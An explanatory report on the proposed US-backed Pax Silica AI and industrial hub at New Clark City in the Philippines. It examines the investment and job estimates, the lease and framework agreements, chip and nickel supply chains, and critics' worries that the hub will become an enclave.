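# The US-backed AI hub at New Clark City in the Philippines: the $10 billion estimate, the 99-year lease and the dispute over sovereignty

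## What is the planned hub, and who is behind it?

A planned US-backed industrial hub north of Manila could draw about $10 billion in initial investment, according to the head of the Philippine state company that owns the site. The estimate comes from a Bloomberg interview cited in TNW's *The US-Philippines AI hub now has a price tag* (11 June 2026). Manila could also offer the United States a lease of up to 99 years on the land.

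The official is Joshua Bingcang, president of the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), which converts former military bases to civilian use. The hub would cover 4,000 acres (about 1,620 hectares) of New Clark City, a planned city in Tarlac province. Data centres, chip and logistics businesses and green energy would come first, with mineral processing as a later ambition. It would be the first physical project of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping that aims to secure AI supply chains. The two governments have yet to agree on the hub's terms, which *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026) described as unsettled on 23 November. The $10 billion figure is therefore one official's projection, and the 99-year lease is an option.

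### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") in Washington on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, is its architect, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). He had taken office two months before the launch and had earlier advised the chief executive of Palantir, a US data-analysis company. The members want to depend less on vulnerable supply chains and produce more among themselves, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank. These chains extend from critical minerals and energy through semiconductors to the data centres where AI models run.

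The seven founders signed a short text, the Pax Silica Declaration, which is reproduced in full in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The signatories use soft verbs (affirm, recognise, believe, encourage and seek), and one of their firmest promises is that they "will endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. The declaration does not name China, but it includes a complaint about "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", which Washington usually directs at Beijing. It does not mention industrial zones, land or leases. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding two days after the summit. Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* notes that it is two pages long and has no enforcement mechanism.

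The Philippines signed on 16 April 2026 as the thirteenth member. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, US to build 1,619-hectare 'economic security zone' in Luzon* (2026) listed the other twelve the next day as Australia, Finland, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some reports also count thirteen members but name different ones. TNW's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*, for example, includes the Netherlands and leaves out Sweden. The Dutch had taken part from early on, but Helberg announced their formal entry only in June, at a summit in Washington where he also announced the entry of Germany, Greece and the European Commission.

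The grouping has since doubled. Norway signed in May. In late June the US State Department named ten signatories that had joined that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Paraguay became the 26th on 23 October, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026).

Two other texts are associated with Pax Silica, but neither concerns the land in Tarlac. Thirty-five countries have signed an AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over strict regulation of AI. In November 2026 ten countries signed a San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) does not include the Philippines in its list of the ten, so membership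 of Pax Silica does not by itself make a country a signatory.

### The April 2026 announcement

Mining led the Philippines to Pax Silica. The country signed a critical minerals pact with the United States in February 2026, and a month later trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo said it was "very interested" in joining the wider grouping, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines seeks Pax Silica seat to lure mining investment* (2026).

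The BCDA made a hurried offer of land in April. Bingcang told Bloomberg that a colleague had asked whether he had 5,000 acres for the Americans. "I don't have that space, but tell them 'yes,' let me worry after," he recalled answering, because he feared they would look in Vietnam or Malaysia instead. On 9 April the BCDA sent Helberg a proposal for a 4,000-acre "Pax Silica Coordination Office", according to Daily Tribune's *Clark AI hub seen breaking ground before 2028* (2026). One week later Rodolfo signed the declaration and Helberg announced the hub. That left little time to study the site, and in late April Bingcang was still describing surveys, investigation and design as future work.

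On 16 April, the State Department published a media note on the Philippines' entry into Pax Silica and a fact sheet on the hub, which it called an Economic Security Zone. According to Manila Bulletin's report on the two documents, the Philippines offered the site to "surge production for inputs vital to US supply chains". The fact sheet cites the country's large reserves of nickel, copper, chromite and cobalt as part of the attraction. The department expects the zone to be the first in a network across several continents that will compete with, and eventually displace, the concentrated supply chains on which the world now relies.

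The fact sheet is much vaguer about what would be built in Tarlac. GMA News' *PH, US plan 4,000-acre industrial hub in Luzon Economic Corridor* (2026) reports that market demand, the host country's strengths and the needs of the allied network would decide which industries come, and that Washington gave neither a timeline nor an investment figure. The fact sheet describes joining American "institutions and legal regimes" to Philippine labour, minerals and energy, wording that set off much of the later argument about whose law would apply. It does not specify how the two countries would govern the zone together.

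One piece of land now goes by several names. Washington's "Economic Security Zone" is the BCDA's "Coordination Office", and BCDA's *New Clark City to serve as AI hub* adds a third label, "Golden Node", for what Helberg describes as a manufacturing ecosystem "AI-native from day one". None of these is an established category of Philippine law in the way that a special economic zone is. (In a special economic zone investors get tax and customs incentives, while national law and courts still apply.)

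### The site and its owner

New Clark City is in Tarlac, on land that was once part of the US military reservation around Clark Air Base. The reservation was far larger than the base, whose airfield is in Pampanga, the next province to the south. Its runways now serve Clark International Airport, which is outside the hub. Because "Clark" can mean the base, the airport, the free port or the new city, reports often confuse them. Domingo's *50 firms keen on PH 'Pax Silica' hub* put New Clark City in Pampanga and called the site a portion of Clark, and other accounts say the Americans are returning to the air base itself. TNW's June report correctly described the site as "near" the base.

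The BCDA owns the land and plans to keep it. Under the arrangement Bingcang and Rodolfo presented on 24 April, the United States would be the "master lessee", renting the whole site, building the roads and utilities, and leading development. American firms would supply most of the investment, and the BCDA would not need to draw on the national budget. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine-US 'economic security zone' eyes groundbreaking before Marcos steps down in 2028* (2026), the BCDA would keep final approval over who moves in and could impose penalties or end the contract after a breach. Bingcang said in June that Washington, not Manila, was courting the investors.

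He has called this a normal commercial agreement and pointed to earlier foreign partners around Clark. The Japanese government worked on New Clark City's master plan, Singapore's Changi took part in the airport project, and South Korea joined a water supply venture. The comparison is limited because, as he described them, those partners each took on a plan or a single facility, and none leased a whole district to develop for others.

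The site lies within the Luzon Economic Corridor, a programme of the United States, Japan and the Philippines to link Subic, Clark, Manila and Batangas through infrastructure and industry. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it at a summit in Washington in April 2024. The Trump administration continued the programme, and in July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced $15 million for private-sector development along the corridor, according to Second Line of Defense's *The Luzon Economic Corridor and Pax Silica* (2026).

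Some of the corridor's projects would serve the hub directly. In March 2026, a month before the hub became public, the BCDA and a fuel-storage company owned by the US investor I Squared Capital agreed to study a 45-mile pipeline from Subic Bay. The pipeline would reach Basa Airbase, Clark Airport and New Clark City, according to a corridor document from the Embassy of Japan in the Philippines. The hub is thus a late addition to a plan that two US administrations have backed, although Pax Silica and the idea of an American master lessee are new.

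### The declaration, the framework agreement and the lease

News outlets have announced a "deal" for the hub in headlines several times. Context.ph ran the headline *Philippine, US forge multi-billion AI hub deal* in May 2026, but in the article Helberg said that two years of negotiation were just beginning. Much of the confusion comes from treating separate documents as one.

Rodolfo signed the declaration on 16 April. Its only effect was to bring the Philippines into Pax Silica. Rodolfo described it as a standard template for all signatories that creates no enforceable obligations.

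The framework agreement would set the terms for the hub, but nobody has signed it. The BCDA and the State Department were working on it by June. In July, Finance Secretary Frederick Go hoped to sign within the year, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines eyes Pax Silica framework deal with US within this year* (2026). A week later, Bingcang said the two sides were exchanging drafts and he expected a final text in two or three months. The State Department wanted to sign in November, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL, US finalize draft for Pax Silica AI hub framework* (2026). That target slipped. Marcos said before Donald Trump's November visit to Manila that the hub was not on the agenda, and trade officials now speak of signing by the end of the year.

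The lease, which would hand over the use of the land, would come after the framework. Bingcang has named the Investors' Lease Act and the law that set up the BCDA as its legal basis, according to Daily Tribune's *Investors’ Lease Act, BCDA Law to govern Pax Silica’s AI hub* (2026). In April he expected a formal lease within six months, but that period ended in October with the framework still unsigned.

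Manila has signed more than a statement of principles. In the same week as the declaration, the two sides signed a fourth document, a preliminary term sheet for the land, which the Philippine Board of Investments later posted online. It gives the United States two years without lease payments, as an "unconditional in-kind contribution" from the Philippines. A separate agreement would set the rent from the third year on, and any renewal would need the written consent of both sides. The two sides still have to negotiate that rent, the length of the lease and the rules inside the hub.

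The construction timeline is equally uncertain. Manila Bulletin reported from the same briefing on 24 April that construction could start within two years, before Marcos leaves office in June 2028, while Zapanta, in *2028 switch-on eyed for Pax Silica hub*, reported that operations were at least two years away. The first account is more plausible, because Bingcang said at the time that preparation alone can take up to five years for a project of this size, and TNW reported in May that the official target was to break ground before the end of 2028.

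### Timeline

- 12 December 2025: seven countries sign the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington.
- February 2026: the Philippines and the United States sign a critical minerals pact.
- 13 March 2026: Manila Bulletin reports that the Philippines wants to join Pax Silica.
- 9 April 2026: the BCDA offers Helberg a 4,000-acre site.
- 16 April 2026: the Philippines signs the declaration, and Helberg announces the hub.
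- 24 April 2026: Philippine officials present the preliminary term sheet to reporters.
- 18 May 2026: Helberg tours New Clark City with company executives, and officials unveil a marker for the hub.
- 11 June 2026: news outlets carry Bingcang's $10 billion estimate and the possible 99-year lease.
- 25 June 2026: the EU's signature becomes public in European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).
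- 15 July 2026: Bingcang says the two sides are exchanging drafts of the framework agreement.
- 27 July 2026: Marcos puts the hub at the centre of the technology agenda in his State of the Nation Address, as reported by Silvestre (2026), in *Gov’t pushes Pax Silica as Marcos Jr. puts project at center*.
- 14 August 2026: the Philippine Senate holds a hearing on Pax Silica, which Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* draws on.
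- 23 October 2026: Paraguay becomes the 26th signatory of the declaration.
- Mid-November 2026: Trump visits Manila, and the two governments sign nothing on the hub.
- 23 November 2026: Smith reports that trade officials still aim for a framework agreement by the end of the year.

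## How firm is the $10 billion figure, and how many jobs would follow?

Bingcang made the $10 billion estimate in an interview on 11 June 2026. Venzon and Calonzo reported it for Bloomberg the same day in *US-backed Philippines AI hub could draw at least US$10 bil in investments*. The headline uses "at least", but the article uses "about". Bingcang expected more high-end investment to follow. TNW quoted him as saying "just the start", but in the Bloomberg article the phrase is part of the reporters' paraphrase.

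An oil shock from the Iran war was then hurting the Philippines badly because the country imports heavily and depends on domestic consumption for growth. Bingcang called the hub "a way to catch up in terms of industrial activity" for a country that had long relied on services and imports.

Bingcang did not tell Bloomberg how he reached the estimate. The article lists no projects, gives no breakdown by industry or timeline for the money, and names no company that had committed any of it. Bingcang was also not especially well placed to know what investors intended, because Washington is in charge of finding them. Young Liu, the chairman of the electronics maker Foxconn, toured the site in May, but Bingcang told the reporters he had not held discussions with Liu. The feasibility study was still to come in late April, according to Manila Bulletin, so he probably made the estimate before anyone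 had finished studying the site. His agency is the landlord, so it also has good reason to promote the hub.

The $10 billion would come from private investors, not the US government. They would pay for everything but the land, including power and water, Bingcang told the Philippine Senate in August, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026). American public money has so far gone mostly to other things. Washington is putting $250 million into an investment fund for Pax Silica as a whole, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration targets $4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors*. IBON's *Pax Silica’s Cookie-Crumb Investments Will Not Feed the Philippines* notes that the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, invested $600 million in a critical minerals venture that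 is looking at mining groups across Southeast Asia. The same lender has approved funding to study a gas terminal and power plant in New Clark City, BusinessWorld reported in July, but the plant itself would need separate financing.

### The later estimates

Six weeks after the interview, Bingcang gave much larger figures. At a briefing in the presidential palace on 23 July, he put the investment at $40 billion to $70 billion "once fully developed" and the jobs at more than 130,000, according to SunStar's *BCDA says Pax Silica project could generate over 130,000 high-quality jobs*. Campued's *BCDA debunks ‘myths’ concerning Pax Silica project* gives the full jobs projection from the same briefing as 130,000 to 190,000 direct jobs and 500,000 to 800,000 indirect ones. Indirect jobs are normally at suppliers and other outside businesses that depend on a project. The BCDA's ranges imply about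 four indirect jobs for every direct one, but Campued gives no source for that ratio.

The Senate hearing in August produced larger, round numbers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs cites the hearing for about 200,000 direct jobs and roughly $70 billion over the next decade, but does not name the speaker. These are almost certainly the top of the July range, rounded up. PTV News' *PBBM*, also from August, still gave up to 190,000 jobs and $40 billion to $70 billion. Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) attributed 200,000 jobs and "up to" $70 billion to the plan's supporters. Like the Institute's account, it left out the $40 billion lower estimate.

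The period is harder to settle. Gulf News' *Philippines’ AI hub push faces skills, power generation and jobs test* spreads the same $40 billion to $70 billion over 30 years, not ten. Thirty years fits the BCDA's own schedule better. Villanueva's *Pax Silica AI hub to start development in 3-5 years* reports that in August Bingcang expected a first phase of around 500 hectares within three to five years and full operation within 30. Over 30 years instead of ten, $70 billion would average $2.3 billion a year rather than $7 billion.

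The Philippine ambassador in Washington gave the highest figure for the hub, up to 300,000 jobs by 2027, according to *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for Filipinos* (Oliquino, 2026). The date cannot be right for jobs at the site, because three days before that report Bingcang had set out a schedule with contract negotiations in 2026, planning in 2027 and construction from early 2028. The number is also far above the BCDA's maximum for direct jobs and less than half its minimum for direct and indirect jobs together.

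A figure of one million jobs also circulates. Eva (2026), in *PHL seen to draw more investments, jobs under US-led Pax Silica*, traced it to a statement from the presidential palace about the entire Luzon Economic Corridor, not the hub.

| Who gave the figure | Investment | Jobs | Period or scope | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential palace, May | none given | up to 1 million | whole Luzon Economic Corridor | Eva |
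| Bingcang, June | about $10 billion | none given | "initial", no dates | Venzon and Calonzo |
| Bingcang, July | $40–70 billion | 130,000–190,000 direct | at full development | SunStar and Campued |
| Ambassador in Washington, July | no total | up to 300,000 | by 2027 | Oliquino |
| Unnamed speaker, Senate hearing, August | about $70 billion | about 200,000 direct | investment over a decade | Australian Institute of International Affairs |

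Bingcang's June and July figures are compatible if the $10 billion is a first instalment of the larger sum. The ambassador's figure does not fit with them, and neither do some of the BCDA's revenue promises. *PH must not squander Pax Silica opportunity* says Bingcang forecast up to 180 billion pesos in annual revenue. Hilotin's *Apple, Nvidia, TSMC on Philippines wish list* gives the same 180 billion as government income over the project's lifetime. At the July briefing, the BCDA projected 60 billion pesos of lease income over 25 years and 68 billion to 75 billion pesos a year in withholding tax. The tax alone would bring in 180 billion pesos in less than three years of full operation, so the lifetime figure looks too low. The annual figure is more than double the yearly tax and rent combined, so it would have to include other taxes or the companies' own sales.

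The tax projection is ambitious. If all the revenue came from taxes on direct employees' wages, each employee would have to pay at least 358,000 pesos a year, which implies a very well-paid workforce.

The export forecast is also ambiguous. Campued reports a "full export potential" of $200 billion for the project, while Villanueva says the hub would raise the whole country's exports to about that amount. Philippine goods exports reached a record $84.48 billion in 2025. Campued's wording implies that one industrial estate would export more than twice as much as the whole country does now. Villanueva's version is more plausible, though it still requires national exports to more than double.

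### Which companies have committed?

Officials have given several counts of interested companies but have not named one with a signed commitment to build in the hub. During his visit in May, Helberg said that at least 20 firms were interested, according to The Manila Times' *Firms said to be keen on investing in AI hub* (2026). His own words were weaker than the headline, describing each company present as "interested in potentially being a part" of the effort. By June the BCDA was counting more than 50, including several trillion-dollar technology firms, according to Newswav's *Recto*. In July the count was at least 30 in SunStar's account of Bingcang's briefing and 20 to 30 in Campued's. The lower counts may mean that officials had tightened their definition of interest or that some companies had lost interest, but there is no way to tell without a published list.

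In September Bingcang said the government hoped to attract Apple, Nvidia, TSMC, MediaTek, United Microelectronics, Qualcomm, AMD and Broadcom, according to Hilotin. The BCDA planned to approach them only after signing the agreement with Washington. "We are going to invite them once the ecosystem is available," Bingcang said. Only TSMC and United Microelectronics are contract chipmakers. The others mostly design products and pay other companies to manufacture them, so if Nvidia or Qualcomm came, they would be more likely to bring a supplier or a design office than a chip factory.

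Officials acknowledged at the August hearing that foreign investors had not yet submitted a development plan, Newsbytes.PH reported. The $70 billion figure therefore could not be a total of projects that companies had proposed for the site.

Companies have good reasons to wait, because the terms of the lease are still open and the Philippines has a history of reversing policies when governments change. Bingcang himself raised the problem of policy reversals in the Bloomberg interview. Some local businesses are more impatient. Jaime Augusto Zobel de Ayala, the chairman of the conglomerate Ayala, said in July that business groups might start to map their own path into the project "rather than wait to be given instructions", BusinessWorld reported. Philippine and foreign investors are also exploring ways to supply the hub with electricity, according to *Pax Silica’s power needs to attract Maharlika,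 foreign investors*. Hilotin reports preliminary talks between the BCDA and at least three other countries.

The firmest plans nearby are in logistics. In April, Bingcang expected UPS to open a large sorting facility at Clark by September, and FedEx to start building a regional hub there. Both projects grew out of the existing Clark complex and are not evidence of demand for the new site.

### The figures to scale

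Spread over 1,620 hectares, $10 billion is about $6.2 million a hectare. The BCDA's master plan keeps at least 40 per cent of the area for parks and other open space, which raises the figure to about $10 million for each hectare companies could build on. If Bingcang had only the first 500 hectares in mind, the figure would be $20 million a hectare.

Bingcang attached no jobs figure to the first $10 billion, but the larger estimate allows a rough calculation. Seventy billion dollars for 200,000 direct jobs is $350,000 a job, and the two ends of the July range give about $310,000 and $370,000. At those ratios, $10 billion would support roughly 27,000 to 32,000 direct jobs.

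That cost per job is high for the Philippines but not absurd. President Marcos said the Green Lane, a government fast-track scheme, had helped along more than 6 trillion pesos of investment that should create over 400,000 jobs, according to SunStar's *Marcos*. That is about 15 million pesos a job, or $260,000 at 57 pesos to the dollar. The BCDA's own zones look cheaper, at about $134,000 a job. They drew 53.5 billion pesos of investment in the first seven months of 2025, with around 7,000 jobs expected, according to InsiderPH's *BCDA logs ₱53.5B in Jan-July investments, up 64% year-on-year* (2025). All these job numbers are forecasts by the agencies promoting the investment, so they are a weak check on one another.

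A chip fabrication plant has quite different economics. When TSMC was building its first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, it expected the plant to cost about $8.6 billion and create about 1,700 jobs, or about $5 million a job. Kumamoto makes older types of chip, and plants for the most advanced ones cost much more. A single plant like Kumamoto's would use most of the first $10 billion and employ about 1 per cent of the workers the BCDA projects.

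Assembly plants are far cheaper. In July 2025 the Philippine Economic Zone Authority (PEZA) approved a plant in Batangas, south of Manila, that will make computers, electronics and semiconductor devices for export to the United States. It will cost more than 13 billion pesos (about $230 million), according to the Daily Guardian's *PEZA investments double to PHP 90.96B in 2025 surge*. At that price, $10 billion would pay for more than 40 such plants.

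The BCDA's job figures therefore make sense only if cheaper, labour-intensive plants fill most of the site. Data centres would lower the number, and Bingcang conceded in July that they create few jobs. But his $10 billion estimate in June was for a hub whose first projects included data centres, and by August he was ruling out large ones on the site. He never broke the estimate down, so it is unclear how much of it depended on data centres.

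The initial $10 billion is more than the Philippines' net foreign direct investment for all of 2024, which the central bank recorded at about $8.9 billion. Spread over five years, it would add a little over a fifth to that annual inflow. The full $70 billion would add almost 80 per cent a year if it came over a decade, and about a quarter if it took 30 years. These are upper limits, because local investors may supply part of the money and companies may borrow some of it locally.

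The hub would also be a large step up for the BCDA. The initial estimate is more than ten times its 53.5 billion pesos (about $940 million) in early 2025, which covered all of its zones, including New Clark City, and was up 64 per cent on the year before. The national plan for AI infrastructure, which also depends on private capital, totals $34.4 billion, according to Zapanta (2026), in *PH sets $34-B plan to catch up in AI race*. The top of the BCDA's range for the New Clark City site alone is twice the total for the national plan.

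### Could call-centre workers take the jobs?

The question matters because the Philippines has built a large industry on work outsourced by companies in richer countries. The industry, known locally as IT-BPM (information technology and business process management), includes call centres, back offices and software services, and employed more than 1.9 million people in 2025, according to Smith. Call-centre workers already say AI tools make their jobs more demanding. It is uncertain how many will lose those jobs, and Smith cites the International Labour Organization's distinction between automating some of a worker's tasks and replacing the worker.

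The hub could absorb only a small part of that workforce. Bingcang expects foreigners to fill about 10 per cent of the positions, which would leave 117,000 to 171,000 direct jobs for Filipinos at full development, or 6 to 9 per cent of current IT-BPM employment. Those jobs would also come slowly. Hilotin reports that the first companies could arrive three to five years after the project starts and that complete development may take up to 30. A call-centre agent who loses work to software in 2027 could not move to a factory job at the hub, because the site in Tarlac, about 100 kilometres north of Manila, would still be at the planning stage.

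Skills are a further obstacle. Smith argues that call-centre jobs and jobs at a chip plant are not interchangeable, and Bingcang describes the people he wants to keep in the country as engineers, researchers and computer science graduates. *Pax Silica and the Philippine Industrial Upgrading Challenge* (Balaoing-Pelkmans, 2026) draws on consultations with electronics and IT-BPM firms, which reported shortages in software development, cloud engineering and cybersecurity, among other specialisms. Stakeholders found that training programmes often still aim at low- and medium-skilled work. Companies that had moved into more complex services had usually spent years training their own staff.

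Balaoing-Pelkmans is more hopeful about the upper end of the IT-BPM industry, where some firms already run cloud systems, provide cybersecurity or do engineering work for foreign clients. She suggests that the Philippines may gain more from expanding such services than from chip fabrication alone. People in those firms could plausibly work for companies in the hub, perhaps without moving to Tarlac, but typical call-centre agents would need substantial retraining to do the same work.

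Assembly-line jobs would probably require less preparation, but the BCDA has not said how many of the jobs would be for operators and how many for engineers. EconoTimes' *Philippines' Pax Silica Announcements Omit Engineer Hiring Target* (2026) cites an industry group's estimate that the whole sector needs 5,875 engineers in 2026. If one in 20 of the hub's first 130,000 jobs went to an engineer, the hub alone would need 6,500.

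Bingcang said in July that the State Department had signed a memorandum with Stanford University to help Pax Silica members prepare their workforces, according to BusinessWorld. Smith wants the Philippine government to go further by naming the firms that will hire, saying who will pay for the training and giving workers a part in designing it. The government can hardly name the firms before a company has agreed to come.

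## What would be made there, and would it move the country beyond chip assembly?

The "AI" in "AI hub" refers mostly to the customers. On current plans the site would hold factories for the chips, electronics and processed minerals that AI companies need, and few data centres. "This project is not about data centers," Bingcang told reporters at Clark on 6 August, according to GMA News' *BCDA*. A day later he qualified this, Villanueva reports, saying that any data centres on the site would serve the chip companies there, while "hyperscalers", the very large facilities with customers around the world, would have to go outside the 1,620 hectares.

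The BCDA had been less strict before. In April it expected minerals processing, semiconductor manufacturing and "AI-driven industrial operations", according to Zapanta's *New Clark City to host US-backed AI zone*. Data centres were among the first projects Bingcang mentioned in June, and they were still on the list of investments sought later that month, according to *Cabinet eyes Clark as semiconductor, AI hub under Luzon Economic Corridor* (Reyes, 2026). In July Bingcang's list included "computing, and data infrastructure", Campued reports. At the same briefing, according to SunStar, Bingcang said the BCDA might invite data centres, though only one or two of the 30 or so interested companies operated them. The August statement came after weeks of criticism over the power and water the hub would use.

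Washington has not ruled out any industry. The State Department's April text, quoted in DZRH's *PH, USA launches plans for economic security zone* (2026), leaves the choice of industries partly to "market demand", which would allow data centres if investors wanted them. The BCDA could refuse them if it keeps final approval over tenants, but the framework agreement is still unsigned. Sonny Africa, who heads the IBON Foundation, a left-leaning research group in Manila, suspects that the data centres may go elsewhere in the Luzon Economic Corridor (Geronimo, 2026, *Pax Silica may bring billions, but not Filipino industries, IBON says*), and Bingcang's statement does not exclude that.

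Bingcang's model for the factories is the special economic zones of Calabarzon, the region south of Manila where many electronics companies have plants. He made the comparison to reassure people who feared data centres. But Calabarzon is the centre of the chip assembly industry that the hub is supposed to improve on.

### The chip supply chain

Engineers first design a chip with specialised software. A fabrication plant, or "fab", then builds the circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. This is the most expensive step and needs extremely precise machines. Another factory cuts the finished wafer into individual chips, mounts and connects them (assembly), encloses them for protection (packaging) and checks that they work (testing). The fab uses silicon, gases and chemicals, while packaging uses metals such as copper, nickel and gold. Design and fabrication earn most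 of the money.

The Philippines works mainly at the end of this chain. It exported $49.64 billion of semiconductors and electronics in 2025, almost three-fifths of its goods exports, Zapanta reports. According to Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, 73 per cent of the country's semiconductor manufacturing services specialise in assembly, testing and packaging. Fairchild, Intel and Texas Instruments opened plants for this work in the 1970s, but the OECD's *Examining the domestic Philippine semiconductor ecosystem* found that nobody had yet built a chip fabrication plant in the country.

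Export totals overstate what the country earns. Foreign inputs make up almost 40 per cent of the value of its exports of computers, electronics and optical products, according to the OECD. If that share still holds, about $30 billion of the 2025 total was value added in the Philippines, and some of that was profit for foreign owners.

The country's share of world exports of finished chips also fell, from 3.47 per cent in 2018 to 2.82 per cent in 2021. The income of the large companies that dominate electronic components stayed at or below its 2012 level through 2021. Most of the OECD's figures stop in 2021, so they miss any later recovery.

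The Philippines could move beyond chip assembly into design, advanced packaging or fabrication, and it has made a start on design. Two Filipino companies, Xinyx and ESi Labs, design chips, but they had only about 300 employees between them in 2022. The American company Analog Devices also designs chips in the country and planned a research centre in Cavite. The OECD found no evidence of 2.5-D or 3-D packaging in the country. These methods combine several chips side by side or in a stack, and the most powerful AI processors depend on them. They are probably a more realistic next step than a fabrication plant, because the country has 50 years of packaging experience and a plant could use up most of the first $10 billion by itself.

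### From ore to component

The Philippines accounted for 25.41 per cent of world nickel exports in 2024, and its mineral exports reached $7.62 billion in 2025, Zapanta reports. Rodolfo acknowledged in August that most of these exports leave the country unprocessed. Bingcang has ruled out mining at the hub but wants it to turn nickel and copper into higher-value products.

Philippine nickel ore is a soft, clay-like rock that usually contains less than 2 per cent nickel. Processors can smelt it into an alloy of nickel and iron for stainless steel, or dissolve the metal in hot sulphuric acid under pressure to produce a concentrated intermediate product containing nickel and cobalt. A refinery then separates the nickel and cobalt into pure metals or battery chemicals. Other companies make the plating solutions, metal frames and connectors that a chip packager buys.

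The Philippines can do the early part of this. Japan's Sumitomo Metal Mining runs two acid-leaching plants, in Palawan and Surigao del Norte, but sends their output to Japan for refining. The country mainly lacks final refining and the specialist manufacturers that come after it. Philippine exports of raw materials and other inputs for chipmaking are marginal and have shrunk since 2013, according to the OECD. Even the middle of the chain is weak for copper, because Glencore halted the country's only copper smelter, in Leyte, in early 2025.

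Raw nickel ore is mostly waste, so the first stage of processing will probably stay near the mines rather than move to Tarlac. A plant at the hub could more sensibly refine the intermediate product that now goes to Japan. Chip packaging uses little nickel, so even if the hub succeeds, only a small share of Philippine ore would end up in Philippine chips. The plant would also need customers outside the chip industry, such as makers of stainless steel and batteries, which use most of the world's nickel.

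Discarded electronics are another possible source of metal. Thony Dizon of the environmental group BAN Toxics told Geronimo that Pax Silica's demand for minerals could encourage "urban mining", the recovery of metals from electronic waste. Environmental groups fear this would open a new route for waste imports. They have urged the authorities to keep out 184 containers from the United States that they suspect of carrying such waste.

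### The case for the hub

The government argues that the country already has the minerals and the factories but earns too little from either. Finance Secretary Go wants them "actively harnessed to build the industries of the future". Rodolfo says membership of Pax Silica marks the Philippines as a trusted partner and gives it access to innovations that outsiders will not get. Bingcang has promised technology transfer, although GMA News' account of the promise includes no way to enforce it.

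The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, bases its optimism on a US defence law that is phasing in a five-year ban on critical minerals from non-allied countries in the Pentagon's supply chain. Suppliers take years to qualify, so contractors that must comply by 2031 are choosing their sources now. Most of Southeast Asia depends heavily on Chinese capital and technology, but the Philippines depends on them much less. This could be an advantage for a metals refinery, but the demand would be military, while Bingcang describes the hub as "purely commercial".

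Mineral processing is also the most clearly new part of the plan. Inquirer's *Tilting Pax Silica in our favor* accepts that processing could help the country capture more value from its copper and nickel. But it argues that the rest of the plan looks like what the Philippines has done for decades, attracting foreign investors to special zones without leaving the lower end of the chain. Danilo Lachica, who leads the chip industry's main association, called the plan "good" but said it was "too early" to judge the effect on exports.

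### The enclave objection

Critics fear the hub will become an enclave, a zone whose factories import their parts, export their products and have little to do with the economy around them. The Philippines has had such zones before. The economist Athukorala (2021) traces the weak record of Philippine manufacturing to a system of incentives with different conditions inside and outside the export zones. The government had hoped the zones would draw local industry into world trade, but they ended up doing low-end assembly in isolation. Balaoing-Pelkmans, an economist at the University of the Philippines, adds that some zones cover only one large company's compound and leave no room for its suppliers.

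IBON bases its case on the history of individual companies. Africa (2026) writes in *Pax Silica* that Intel opened a plant in Makati in 1974 and invested $1.5 billion over 35 years. By 2008 Intel reportedly accounted for up to $5 billion of the country's electronics exports. It closed the plant in 2009, and Africa argues that it left no real Filipino electronics industry behind. Texas Instruments has been in the country since 1979 and still only assembles and tests chips there. Bulatlat's *Why Pax Silica is bad for the Philippines* (2026) similarly argues that companies have taught workers to run and maintain imported equipment but have kept core research and advanced fabrication elsewhere.

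Africa counts 33 semiconductor companies among the country's 1,000 largest corporations in 2024, of which 31 were foreign and took 97.1 per cent of the revenue. He describes the hub as "providing the address for someone else's industrialization". He notes that the investors would also get long tax breaks and duty-free imports. Duty-free imports help an exporter but give it less reason to look for a supplier in Tarlac.

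Some of this is overstated. The OECD lists several Filipino-owned companies among the industry's key players, including Integrated Micro-Electronics and Cirtek, and says this sets the Philippines apart from its neighbours. Balaoing-Pelkmans found in consultations that Filipino businesses were moving into equipment design, medical devices and engineering services. Africa also points out that manufacturing fell from 25.5 per cent of the economy in 1990 to 17.3 per cent in 2025 while foreign investment in it grew twelvefold. Foreign investment did not prevent the decline, but these figures don't show that it caused it. Services grew quickly over the same period, which may also have reduced manufacturing's share.

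History still supports the critics' main point. Half a century of foreign chip plants created jobs and exports but transferred very little technology to Filipinos. The hub could be different if it brought suppliers, training centres and laboratories onto the same site as the large factories, which Balaoing-Pelkmans regards as a rare opportunity. So far, the BCDA has promised plants like those in Calabarzon.

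Opponents of mining also worry that the hub will speed up extraction whether or not any processing follows. In a July article on Pax Silica's "cookie-crumb" investments, IBON expects politicians to use the country's minerals as bargaining chips at the expense of farmers and Indigenous people. It cites OceanaGold, a gold and copper miner that has pledged $1.9 billion to keep operating in Nueva Vizcaya until 2037 despite strong local opposition. That project does not depend on the hub, but the fear is still reasonable because a mine can sell ore abroad long before anyone finishes a refinery in Tarlac.

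### What Indonesia's nickel ban shows

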